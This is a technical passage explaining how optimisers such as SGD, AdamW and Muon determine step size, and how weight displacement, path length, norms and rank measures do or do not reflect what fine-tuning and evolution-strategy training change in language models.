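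G<sub>t</sub> is the gradient for the weight matrix W, Σ holds the singular values of M<sub>t</sub>, and U and V hold its singular vectors. In practice the program approximates UV<sup>⊤</sup> with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration.

The size of the step follows from a standard fact. The squared Frobenius norm of a matrix (the sum of its squared entries) equals the sum of its squared singular values. A matrix with A rows and B columns has at most min(A, B) nonzero singular values. If all of them equal 1, the norm is √min(A, B). Dividing by the square root of the number of entries, AB, gives the RMS:

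$$\mathrm{RMS} = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\min(A,B)}{AB}} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\max(A,B)}}$$

The RMS is α/64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and α/128 for a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) proved this result in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* and found that the RMS in real training was typically close to the value it predicts.

Multiplying M by a positive constant changes Σ but not U or V. Muon's step is therefore independent of gradient scale, as Si, Zhang and Shen (2025) point out in *AdaMuon*. In theory, the size of the step also does not depend on whether successive gradients agree. A momentum matrix full of noise produces as large a step as one full of consistent signal, provided that neither has a singular value of zero.

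The three optimisers also respond differently to a batch that produces no gradient. In GRPO, the rewards contribute no gradient when all the answers within each group get the same reward. If nothing else contributes one, plain SGD leaves the weights where they are. AdamW moves them about 0.9 times as far as in the previous step, because m shrinks by only a tenth. Muon repeats its previous step at full size, because shrinking the momentum matrix doesn't change its directions.

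### Gradient clipping under each optimiser

Many programs limit the gradient g before passing it to the optimiser. If its norm over all the weights exceeds a threshold τ, the program multiplies the gradient by τ/‖g‖, which reduces the norm to τ and keeps the direction. For example, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.5.

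Under plain SGD, clipping limits the norm of each step to ατ, the learning rate times the clipping threshold. Once the gradient's norm exceeds the threshold, scaling up the reward doesn't change the step. In the two-action example, the gradient has norm 0.71 for a reward of 1 and 7.1 for a reward of 10. A threshold of 0.5 reduces both norms to 0.5, so with a learning rate of 0.1 both steps have norm 0.05.

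Under Adam, the clipping threshold does not limit the step in this way. If every gradient in a run exceeds the threshold, halving it halves every clipped gradient, and Adam cancels that factor of two. Clipping still has an effect because it shrinks some gradients more than others, which changes how much each batch contributes to Adam's running averages.

Under Adam, gradient clipping mainly affects occasional spikes. Suppose a weight's gradient is always 1 except for a single value of 10. Without clipping, the spike raises that step to 1.8α. Fifty steps later, the spike has almost vanished from m but not from v, so the steps are about 4% smaller than they would be without the spike. Clipping the spike to 1 removes both effects. Without clipping, a rare, very large reward can weaken the updates from the ordinary rewards that follow it.

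### What a learning rate says about a run

The table lists the step sizes. It omits momentum for SGD and leaves out weight decay in every row. The Muon rows apply to a single A by B weight matrix, and the last row includes a multiplier that many developers now use.

| Optimiser | RMS of a step | Norm of a step | All gradients ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | α‖g‖/√d | α‖g‖ | Tenfold |
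| AdamW | about 0.2α | about 0.2α√d | No change unless ε matters |
| Muon | α/√max(A, B) | α√min(A, B) | No change |
| Muon with multiplier 0.2√max(A, B) | 0.2α | 0.2α√(AB) | No change |

The learning rate times the gradient norm is the exact size of a plain SGD step, but not of an AdamW step. With a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and a gradient norm of 0.1, the product is 10<sup>−7</sup>, while AdamW's step in a model of 8 billion weights has norm 0.018, which is 180,000 times as large. Doubling the gradient norm would not change the size of the AdamW step.

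For AdamW, the sum of the learning rates over a run is more useful, because multiplying it by c√d gives an estimate of the path length. For the 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 steps at a constant 10<sup>−6</sup> give a sum of 0.001 and a path length of about 18. If the rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, as in Ferbach and colleagues' runs, the sum is about 55% as large and the path length is about 10. Reports that give only the peak rate don't show this difference. Under SGD, the sum alone can't be used to estimate path length, because the length of each step also depends on the gradient norm, which changes from step to step.

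Mukherjee and colleagues trained language models on mathematics with AdamW at a nominal rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> and with SGD at 0.1, a hundred thousand times as high. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached nearly the same average score on six benchmarks, 55.6 with AdamW and 55.8 with SGD. In their programming run, most of AdamW's effective rates were between 1 and 10. These rates multiply m, which for noisy gradients is about 0.23 times the size of a single gradient. At those settings, AdamW would move a typical weight roughly 2 to 20 times as far per step as SGD, despite its far lower nominal rate.

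Published values of weight decay are ambiguous too, because papers use different formulas. In the usual AdamW formula, with λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.001, each step at the peak removes 0.01% of every weight. In Ferbach and colleagues' formula, the peak rate doesn't multiply the decay, so the same λ would remove 10%. In a third convention, used in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the decay is proportional to the square of the current learning rate, so halving the rate reduces the decay to a quarter.

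### Matching Muon's steps to AdamW's

Developers apply Muon only to the matrices in a network's hidden layers and train the remaining weights, such as token embeddings, with AdamW. Liu and colleagues wanted to use one learning rate for both groups. They found that the RMS of AdamW's step was usually 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate, so they multiplied Muon's step for an A × B matrix by 0.2√max(A, B). The square root cancels the effect of the matrix's shape on the RMS, and the 0.2 brings the RMS to AdamW's level.

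To test the constant, they trained small models for 2,000 steps with five target values. The validation loss, where lower is better, was lowest for 0.4 (3.314) and 0.2 (3.325). It was higher for 0.1 (3.374), 0.05 (3.503) and 0.8 (3.543), and AdamW's loss was 3.679. Equal steps still produced weights of different sizes. With a target of 0.2, the RMS of the weights in two representative matrices ended 1.6 and 1.9 times as high as under AdamW.

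Developers still use versions of this rule. *MeqMuon* (2026) replaces 0.2 with an adjustable coefficient chosen to roughly match AdamW. Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau used 1 in one set of experiments in *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026), and say they did not verify it. If AdamW's true constant in those experiments was near 0.2, the rule made Muon's nominal steps about five times as large as AdamW's.

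No single constant can guarantee that the two optimisers' updates match in size, because the size of AdamW's updates depends on the training objective. In another set of experiments, Sincari and colleagues gave both optimisers the same learning rate and trained models on a sequence of text-classification tasks. Muon's median update was 0.91 times the size of AdamW's with a plain training method, and 2.06 times the size with a method that penalises overlap with earlier tasks. The ratio rose because the penalty reduced the size of AdamW's updates, while Muon's stayed nearly the same.

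### A matched comparison on household tasks

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether step size explains a difference between optimisers. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the ALFWorld household tasks, with 200 updates per run and up to 50 actions per attempt. They used GRPO and two related methods that assign credit in more detail. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same situation, and GraphGPO scores each action by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal.

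The baseline used AdamW for every weight, with a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>. The other runs used the original version of Muon for the hidden matrices, with a learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> or 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. In this version, the root-mean-square (RMS) size of a step is the learning rate divided by the square root of the number of inputs to the matrix. Everything else was the same, including the penalty for moving away from the original model.

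For the smallest model, the higher Muon rate raised the average success rate between updates 175 and 200 (late success). The mean gain over five random seeds was 11 percentage points with GRPO, 24 with GiGPO and 11 with GraphGPO, although the 95% interval for GRPO included zero. There was no gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GiGPO, where AdamW already reached 93%.

Ruan and colleagues measured AdamW's hidden-matrix steps over a full GiGPO run and found an RMS of 1.99 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. This is 0.199 times the learning rate, almost exactly the 0.2 that Liu and colleagues had chosen. In a separate probe of five updates with identical starting conditions, the RMS was 2.26 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for AdamW and 7.98 × 10<sup>−7</sup> for Muon at the higher rate. Muon's nominal learning rate was 30 times AdamW's, but its steps were only 3.53 times as large. Gradient norms, which many training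 logs record, were on a similar scale under both optimisers and did not reveal this difference.

The researchers next ran Muon at a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> with the multiplier 0.2√max(A, B), which brought its steps in the probe to 0.80 times the size of AdamW's. In a full GiGPO run with these matched steps, Muon's late success was 25.5%, compared with 38.4% for AdamW and 65.6% for Muon with large steps. Muon therefore lost its advantage, but whether it does worse than AdamW is less certain, because this was one comparison and results varied widely between seeds.

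Larger steps alone do not explain Muon's advantage over AdamW. Raising AdamW's learning rate from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> should give steps with an RMS of about 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, not far below Muon's. With GiGPO and the smallest model, AdamW's late success at the higher rate ranged from 2.6% to 62.8%, with a lower mean than at 10<sup>−6</sup>. At 10<sup>−5</sup>, late success was zero. With GraphGPO and the largest model, however, the increase to 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> raised AdamW's average success over the whole run from 79.2% to 85.3%, close to Muon's 85.6%.

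The matched run also divided movement among the layers differently from the original Muon run. In the smallest model, the original version gives the attention matrices steps with an RMS 2.3 times that of one group of feed-forward matrices, while the matched version gives both the same RMS. Ruan and colleagues therefore conclude that the scaling rule contributed to the gain, but that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the steps' overall size from the effect of their distribution across layers.

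## From single steps to total displacement

Two training runs can take steps of the same size and still finish at very different distances from their starting weights, because the distance also depends on whether the steps agree in direction. If u<sub>i</sub> is the i-th step, the squared displacement after T steps is

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\sum_{i}\|u_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}u_i\cdot u_j$$

The inner product u<sub>i</sub>·u<sub>j</sub> is positive when two steps point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they oppose each other. The table gives the result for steps that all have norm s.

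| Direction of the steps | Displacement | Displacement divided by path length | Displacement after 100 steps of norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | sT | 1 | 100 |
| Unrelated | about s√T | about 1/√T | about 10 |
| Alternately forwards and backwards | 0 or s | 0 or 1/T | 0 |

The square root appears because two random directions in a space of billions of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so the inner products between steps add almost nothing to the squared total displacement.

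Even weak agreement between steps greatly increases the total displacement over a long run. For T steps of equal length s, with an average cosine similarity of ρ between pairs, the displacement is s√(T + T(T − 1)ρ). For 1,000 steps, this is about 32s when ρ is 0 and 105s when ρ is 0.01.

### What the ratio to path length reveals

The ratio of displacement to path length measures how directly the weights moved, but its meaning depends on the number of steps. If the steps are unrelated, the ratio is 0.1 after 100 steps and about 0.03 after 1,000. A ratio of 0.1 after 1,000 steps therefore implies some agreement between the steps.

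Momentum raises the ratio even when the gradients are pure noise, because it spreads each gradient over many steps. With AdamW and β<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, independent noise gives a displacement of about α√(Td), where α is the learning rate and d the number of weights. The path length is about 0.23αT√d, so the ratio is about 4.4/√T, or 0.14 after 1,000 steps. In the earlier example of 8 billion weights and a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, noise alone would produce a displacement of about 2.8 over those 1,000 steps.

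Calculating path length requires the norm of every step, which the training program has to record as it runs. A log of gradient norms can replace these step norms only under plain SGD. Adding up the distances between saved checkpoints underestimates path length because it misses back-and-forth movement between them. Suppose a program saves a checkpoint every 25 steps during a random walk of 100 unit steps. Each of the four segments measures about 5, for a total of about 20. The displacement is about 10, so it appears to be half the path length when it is actually a tenth.

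Gradient-based reinforcement learning seems to combine noisy steps with a steady drift. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training. For more than 70% of the weights, the line explained over 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7), and the typical R² was near 0.8. In supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical R² was around 0.4. A random walk with no drift would also average about 0.4, so 0.8 is evidence of drift.

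The trend persisted when the researchers replaced AdamW with plain SGD, which rules out momentum as its cause. They attribute the trend to the crude reward signal. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so much of each gradient is noise that cancels over many steps, while patterns common to successful answers keep moving the weights in the same direction. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds an even straighter path along a single main direction in each group of weights, with R² above 0.98 in most groups.

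### Evolution strategies as a random walk

Evolution strategies (ES) can move weights far with almost no drift. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* applied ES to all the weights of billion-parameter language models, and Hoy and colleagues used the same kind of update when they compared ES with GRPO.

At each iteration, the program scores N noisy copies of the model, then standardises the scores as GRPO does with the rewards in a group. The step is the learning rate, α, times the average of the noise, weighted by these standardised scores:

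$$u=\alpha\,\frac{Z_1\epsilon_1+Z_2\epsilon_2+\cdots+Z_N\epsilon_N}{N}$$

The noise for copy i, ε<sub>i</sub>, has one independent entry of variance 1 for each weight, and Z<sub>i</sub> is the copy's standardised score.

The random-walk formula given earlier follows from this rule. Consider a weight that has no effect on the score. Its noise is independent of the scores, so the variance of its change in one iteration is (α²/N²) times the sum of the squared Z<sub>i</sub>. Standardisation fixes that sum at N, which leaves α²/N. Adding this over d weights and T independent iterations gives

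$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\frac{\alpha^2 d\,T}{N}$$

The formula does not include the reward, so the weights would be expected to move just as far if the program replaced every score with a random number.

With Hoy and colleagues' settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 iterations per task), the prediction is within 1% of the measured distance after each of the four tasks.

| Training completed | Predicted for a random walk | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
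|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Four times as many iterations doubled the distance, as the square root requires.

ES still learns because the useful part of each step keeps pointing in a similar direction, while the noise does not. In Hoy and colleagues' simplified model, where the reward varies linearly with the weights, the average movement towards higher reward has a norm of at most α per iteration, or 0.075 over 100 iterations. This is less than a thousandth of the total displacement, so the measured distance is almost useless for detecting whether the model learned.

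A longer test, of 500 iterations, gave a similar result. The squared displacement grew almost linearly, at a rate 3.6% below the prediction for the same Qwen model and 2.4% above it for a Llama model with 3.2 billion weights. The exceptions were the small sets of weights that rescale signals between layers. In the Llama model, many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the task constrained them.

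The GRPO runs levelled off within about 50 of their 79 steps. This may be partly because the learning rate falls linearly to zero, so about 86% of its sum over the run comes in the first 50 steps. The paper reports that by step 79, ES had moved 5,200 times farther from the start than GRPO for Qwen and 2,900 times farther for Llama. These are ratios of squared distances, so the distances themselves differ by factors of about 72 and 54.

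The settings also give rough path lengths on Countdown. Each ES step has a norm of about 8.7, so 100 steps give a path of about 870, ten times the displacement. GRPO used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 10<sup>−5</sup>. If its steps had the usual RMS of 0.2 times the learning rate, its path length was about 5, or five times its displacement. The ES path would then be about 170 times as long as the GRPO path, while the ES displacement was 87 times as large.

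Under the same assumptions, pure gradient noise would have moved GRPO's weights a distance of about 3.3, more than three times the measured distance. Many steps were probably smaller than estimated, cancelled one another or disappeared in rounding, so the small displacement doesn't show that GRPO took a direct route.

### Similar accuracy at different distances

ES and GRPO reached almost the same accuracy on Countdown (75.1% and 74.5%, up from 20.5% before training), though ES used about 3.7 times as much computation. The ES model's weights moved 87 times as far as the GRPO model's, but its answers to the puzzles changed less. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.21 nats for ES (0.19 to 0.23 over three random seeds) and 0.38 for GRPO (0.29 to 0.45).

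So weight distance and output change rank the two methods in opposite orders on this task, but not on every task. When training continued on mathematics, the median change in the model's mathematical answers was 0.080 nats under ES and 0.009 under GRPO. ES also caused the larger median change during chemistry training (1.10 against 0.12), but the smaller one on BoolQ (0.10 against 0.24). In a single Llama run on Countdown, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.069 and 0.072. The ratio of ES's output change to GRPO's varied from about 0.4 to 9 across the Qwen tasks, so no constant factor converts the distance under one method into the equivalent distance under the other.

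ES also seems to change answers on tasks other than the one being trained more than GRPO does. Training on mathematics changed the chemistry answers by an average of 0.62 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO. Over the whole sequence, the average change on the other tasks was 53% of the change on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three seeds and the standard deviation for ES was 41 percentage points. One GRPO run did change the BoolQ answers by more than 4 nats during chemistry training.

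Hoy and colleagues moved the original model's weights in a straight line towards each trained model, and then beyond it, to see what a given distance does in each direction. In the GRPO direction, accuracy on the trained task rose to its final level within a very short distance and then fell quickly. In the ES direction, it improved gradually over a much longer distance. Moving in the ES direction lowered scores on general-knowledge and instruction-following tests about as much as moving in a random direction, while moving in the GRPO direction lowered them more per unit of distance.

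Training also moved the two models away from the original in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001. Yet models on the straight line between them performed about as well on the trained tasks as the two trained models did. Most of the distance between the two models is therefore in directions that barely affect those tasks.

### The dispute over forgetting

The argument that large ES updates cause forgetting comes from *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, a January 2026 paper with a later conference version, *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. ES neared its best Countdown score after about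 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its peak, while GRPO's stayed stable.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because distance grows with every iteration of the random walk. With the paper's settings (α = 0.0005, N = 30), the formula predicts a displacement of about 79 after 500 iterations, whether or not the model forgets anything. Any ability that declined during the run would therefore appear to decline with distance. The GRPO run also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs, which Hoy and colleagues left out of theirs.

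A better test is to change the distance and see whether forgetting changes with it. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* by varying N, the number of noisy copies. The team, which includes several of the developers of ES for language models, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and measured its accuracy on six other tasks, with three runs per setting.

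| Noisy copies per iteration | Predicted distance, relative to 30 copies | Change on Countdown (points) | Average change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | 0.48 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | 0.34 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

Shorter random walks came with less forgetting and no loss of learning. Using more copies also improves the estimate of the useful direction, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. But the researchers got a similar benefit with few copies by adding a form of weight decay that pulls the weights towards their original values. *Hyper-ES* (2026) addresses the same drift by searching only a small set of directions chosen using gradient descent.

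Other results from Schweighofer and colleagues count against distance as a general predictor. In one ES run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8% over the first 300 iterations and then returned to its original level, although a random walk would have kept moving away from the start. Training with GRPO also caused considerable forgetting when the task was ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, and most of the loss was in school mathematics.

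Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that ES moved model weights a long way without causing broad forgetting. Across four models, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. Three of the models were trained on school mathematics and then tested on five unrelated tasks, with 32 attempts at each question. The share of questions they solved at least once rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points under ES and fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points under GRPO. GRPO did better on single-attempt accuracy, which rose by 0.7 to 2.3 points, compared with a change of between −0.5 and +1.4 points under ES.

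The researchers also undid the smallest weight changes. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, resetting 79% of the changed weights to their original values reduced the displacement by only 16% and removed 0.35 of the 3.1 points the model had gained on the mathematics test. Resetting 92% removed 1.26 points, so some of the smaller changes mattered.

Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' experiment came from overfitting to 200 examples. But besides using more data, Ba and colleagues used half the learning rate and fewer iterations. By the random-walk formula, their 1.5-billion-parameter model should have moved only about a third as far as the same model did in the January experiment. That smaller movement could explain the milder effects just as well as the larger training set.

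Ba and colleagues review earlier work and conclude that neither weight distance nor KL divergence has been shown to predict forgetting in general, let alone cause it. The ES experiments support that conclusion for weight distance. Reducing the random walk seems to protect older abilities within one method, but a model trained with GRPO can forget after moving a small fraction of the distance that an ES model can move with its abilities largely intact.

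## Which norm to use, and what a norm of the weights cannot show

The displacements in the previous section are Frobenius norms, which reduce billions of weight changes to one number. Other summaries keep different information. The example below compares three possible updates to a 4×4 weight matrix with 10 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere.

| Summary | A: add 2 to one diagonal entry | B: add 1 to all four | C: add 2 to all four |
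|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Relative update | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The Frobenius norm is the same for A and B because it depends only on the sum of the squared changes. It describes an average effect. For a random input of length 1, the mean squared change in the layer's output is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of columns. That mean is 1 for both A and B. The relative update divides the Frobenius norm of the change by the Frobenius norm of the original weights, which is 20 here. This removes the unit but adds no information about how the change is arranged.

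The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the update can stretch a vector. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) proves that a layer's output changes by at most this factor times the length of the input. For inputs of length 1, update A changes the output by 2 if the input lies along one particular coordinate, and has no effect if it lies along any of the other three. Update B changes the output by exactly 1 for every input of length 1.

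The Frobenius norm of a matrix is at least as large as its spectral norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the matrix's smaller dimension. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) also uses this standard inequality. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the Frobenius norm can be up to 64 times the spectral norm. The ratio is close to that limit for Muon's steps because their singular values are all about equal.

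Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. It is 1 if the change lies in a single direction and r if the change is spread evenly over r directions. Doubling an update doesn't change its stable rank, as B and C show, so stable rank measures how an update is spread across directions, not how large it is.

A per-layer profile gives one of these figures for each layer or matrix. Suppose a model has 100 matrices of norm 1. A change of norm 1 in one matrix and a change of norm 0.1 in every matrix both give a relative update of 10% for the whole model, but the first profile is zero everywhere except in one matrix, while the second is the same in all of them. Profiles are harder to compare between models because networks with different numbers of layers have no obvious layer-by-layer match.

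### Rewriting a network without changing its behaviour

If the two-action policy from earlier computes its logits as ten times the weights, the same change in behaviour needs a weight change only one tenth as large. This scaling also affects training, because each weight has ten times the effect on its logit and the gradient is therefore ten times as large. One step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the logits by (5, −5) instead of (0.05, −0.05), a hundred times as far. Adam's first step moves them ten times as far as it would without the scaling.

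Using the relative update fixes the measurement here, provided the weights don't start at zero. If the logits start at (1, −1), a logit change of (0.05, −0.05) is a relative update of 5% in both versions.

Larger networks allow the same kind of rewriting between adjacent layers. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, between layers. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, use this to prove that rewriting a network can make the Frobenius and spectral norms of its layers arbitrarily large or small. Stable rank is a ratio, so this rescaling doesn't affect it.

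Suppose two adjacent matrices each have norm 1, and training changes only the first, by 0.1. The relative update is 10% for the first matrix, 0% for the second and 7.1% for the two together. If the first matrix and its change are multiplied by ten and the second matrix is divided by ten, the separate figures stay the same, but the combined figure rises to 10%. With the opposite rescaling, it falls to 0.1%. The relative update for a whole model can therefore vary a hundredfold while the model's behaviour stays the same.

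Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can be rescaled in a similar way. Each attention head uses the product of a query matrix and a key matrix to compute how much attention to give each earlier token. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by any positive number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged. Each head can have its own factor, and so can each channel in some feed-forward layers. Rescaling each head by a different factor changes even the relative update of a single matrix, because it changes how much each head contributes to the norm.

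| Rewrite of both checkpoints | Absolute norm | Relative update of one matrix | Relative update of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all weights by the same factor | Changes | Same | Same |
| Multiply one matrix and divide its neighbour | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Use a different factor for each head or neuron | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Reorder neurons or heads | Same | Same | Same |

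Some compression tools rescale adjacent layers in this way, but the natural imbalance between paired matrices was modest in the eight public checkpoints that Kim examined. Balancing them took factors of 0.84 to 1.08. Gradient-based decisions can still be fragile. Kim used gradient norms to choose which attention heads to remove from two versions of a text classifier that made identical predictions. The choices differed in four of 22 heads, and the pruned versions scored 50.9% and 94.8%.

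Reordering distorts the measured difference between two checkpoints when only one of them is reordered. If two hidden neurons have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping them and their outgoing connections leaves the behaviour unchanged, but the relative difference in the first layer is 141%. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how attention heads can be reordered in the same way. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a fixed order, so this mainly matters when subtracting one separately trained model directly from another.

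A large displacement may also be unnecessary for performance. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, then reset single layers to their initial weights. Resetting a middle layer undid its entire displacement, yet many networks kept their accuracy.

### Growing weights and the effective learning rate

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by a positive constant does not change the layer's output, so only the direction of those weights matters. Turning them through a given angle takes a larger step when their norm is larger. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines an effective learning rate that accounts for this. It is the nominal rate divided by the norm of the weights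 if every step has a fixed size, and by the square of the norm if the step is proportional to the gradient, because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow.

If the norm of the weights doubles, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter under plain SGD and to about half under Adam. Lyle and colleagues showed the effect of this by training an image network on random labels and replacing the labels 500 times. With normalisation layers, the weights grew, the gradients shrank and the network did worse on later sets of labels. Rescaling the weights to their original norm after each set preserved the network's ability to learn.

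The relative update solves only part of this problem. A step of norm 0.1 correctly counts as 1% when the weights have norm 10 and as 0.5% when they have norm 20. But doubling every weight before a normalisation layer counts as a relative update of 100%, even though it doesn't change the output.

The relative change in the norm sounds similar to the relative update but is a different measure. If a weight vector turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the norm of the change is 1.41 but the change in the norm is zero. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a complete training run, reports the change in the norm under the name "effective weight-update rate", so its figures are not relative updates in the sense used here.

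The distinction matters because fine-tuning mostly rotates weight matrices rather than rescaling them. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) examined 12 sequences of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between each matrix's singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 at every stage, even when the update was fairly large. They then removed the part of each update that rescales the original singular directions. In 24 of the 25 stages that had improved mathematics scores by at least a point, the model still scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained version. In the other stage, which trained a small model to imitate a far larger one, the model scored 20.3 points lower than the fully trained version.

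### Measuring low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the original weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A. The model uses

$$W + s\,BA$$

where s is a fixed multiplier. The update to the model is therefore sBA. The norms of B and A themselves are misleading, because many pairs have the same product. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) gives the short proof: for any invertible matrix R, (BR)(R<sup>−1</sup>A) = BA.

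For example, let B be the column (1, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0), with s = 1. Their product has one nonzero entry, 0.1. Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the product unchanged but raises the norm of the adapter's parameters from about 1 to about 10. Training also usually begins with B at zero and A at random values, so the adapter has a positive norm before it has changed the model.

The choice of factors also affects later training. Under Kim's formula for plain gradient steps, the part of the next update that comes from changing A becomes 100 times as large after this rescaling, and the part from changing B becomes a hundredth as large. So comparing two adapters by their learning rates is no more reliable than comparing them by their parameter norms.

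Computing the product's Frobenius norm takes little computation because it doesn't require building the full update. The squared norm is s² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (B<sup>⊤</sup>B)(AA<sup>⊤</sup>). Both factors are square matrices with as many rows as the adapter's rank, often a few dozen.

### What noise looks like

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared updates with random matrices of the same shape. Altaf trained each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions with example answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with the words in random order. The table shows five measures of rank for Qwen's instruction training, as fractions of the maximum.

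| Measure | How it works | Update | Random matrix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Counts singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Effective rank | Uses the entropy of the singular values | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| Energy rank | Counts the directions that hold 90% of the squared norm | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | Gives more weight to strong directions | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% |
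| Stable rank | Depends most on the strongest direction | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update looks almost like noise by the first measure but very unlike noise by the last. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Without the second column, a reader would probably take "97% of full rank" to mean that the update had no structure.

Structure in an update also does not show that a model learned something useful. Text with scrambled words produced the most concentrated updates in both models, with a stable rank of 0.042 in Qwen, although a model can learn little from it beyond word frequencies. Altaf could not explain this result.

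A second experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. Altaf trained Qwen on 10,000 pairs, then repeated the training with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of them. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of new pairs and the second in 51%, which is about chance. Yet the two updates had the same Frobenius norm, 1.37, and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055.

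The random-walk estimate for AdamW comes very close to that norm. Training took about 570 steps, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and a cosine schedule, and the matrices that Altaf measured hold about 358 million weights. If the rate fell to zero, its mean square was 0.375 times the squared peak, and gradient noise alone would give a displacement of

$$5\times10^{-6}\times\sqrt{0.375\times570\times3.58\times10^{8}}\approx1.38$$

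The same estimate for Qwen's instruction training is 9.9, and the measured norm was 10.4. For SmolLM2 it is about 9.3, well below the measured 14.9, so noise does not always account for the whole distance. But in the DPO runs, the learning rate, number of steps and number of weights predict the norm almost exactly, and the norm does not show whether the model learned the preferences.

The direction of the update did differ. The updates from two runs with real preferences and different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.084, while the updates from the second of these runs and the swapped run had a similarity of 0.001. In both comparisons, the two runs shared 16% of their training pairs. With only one swapped run, it is unclear how much of the agreement between the real runs came from learning the preferences.

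In a third experiment, Altaf added random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the Frobenius norm of the real post-training update in every attention and feed-forward matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 59.5% to between 4.1% and 5.8%. The real update produces the instruction-following model, which scored 64.5% with its own prompt format. One of the random updates also had the real update's singular values, so its Frobenius norm, relative update, spectral norm, stable rank and per-layer profile all matched. It differed from the real update only in its directions, and the resulting model scored 5.8%.

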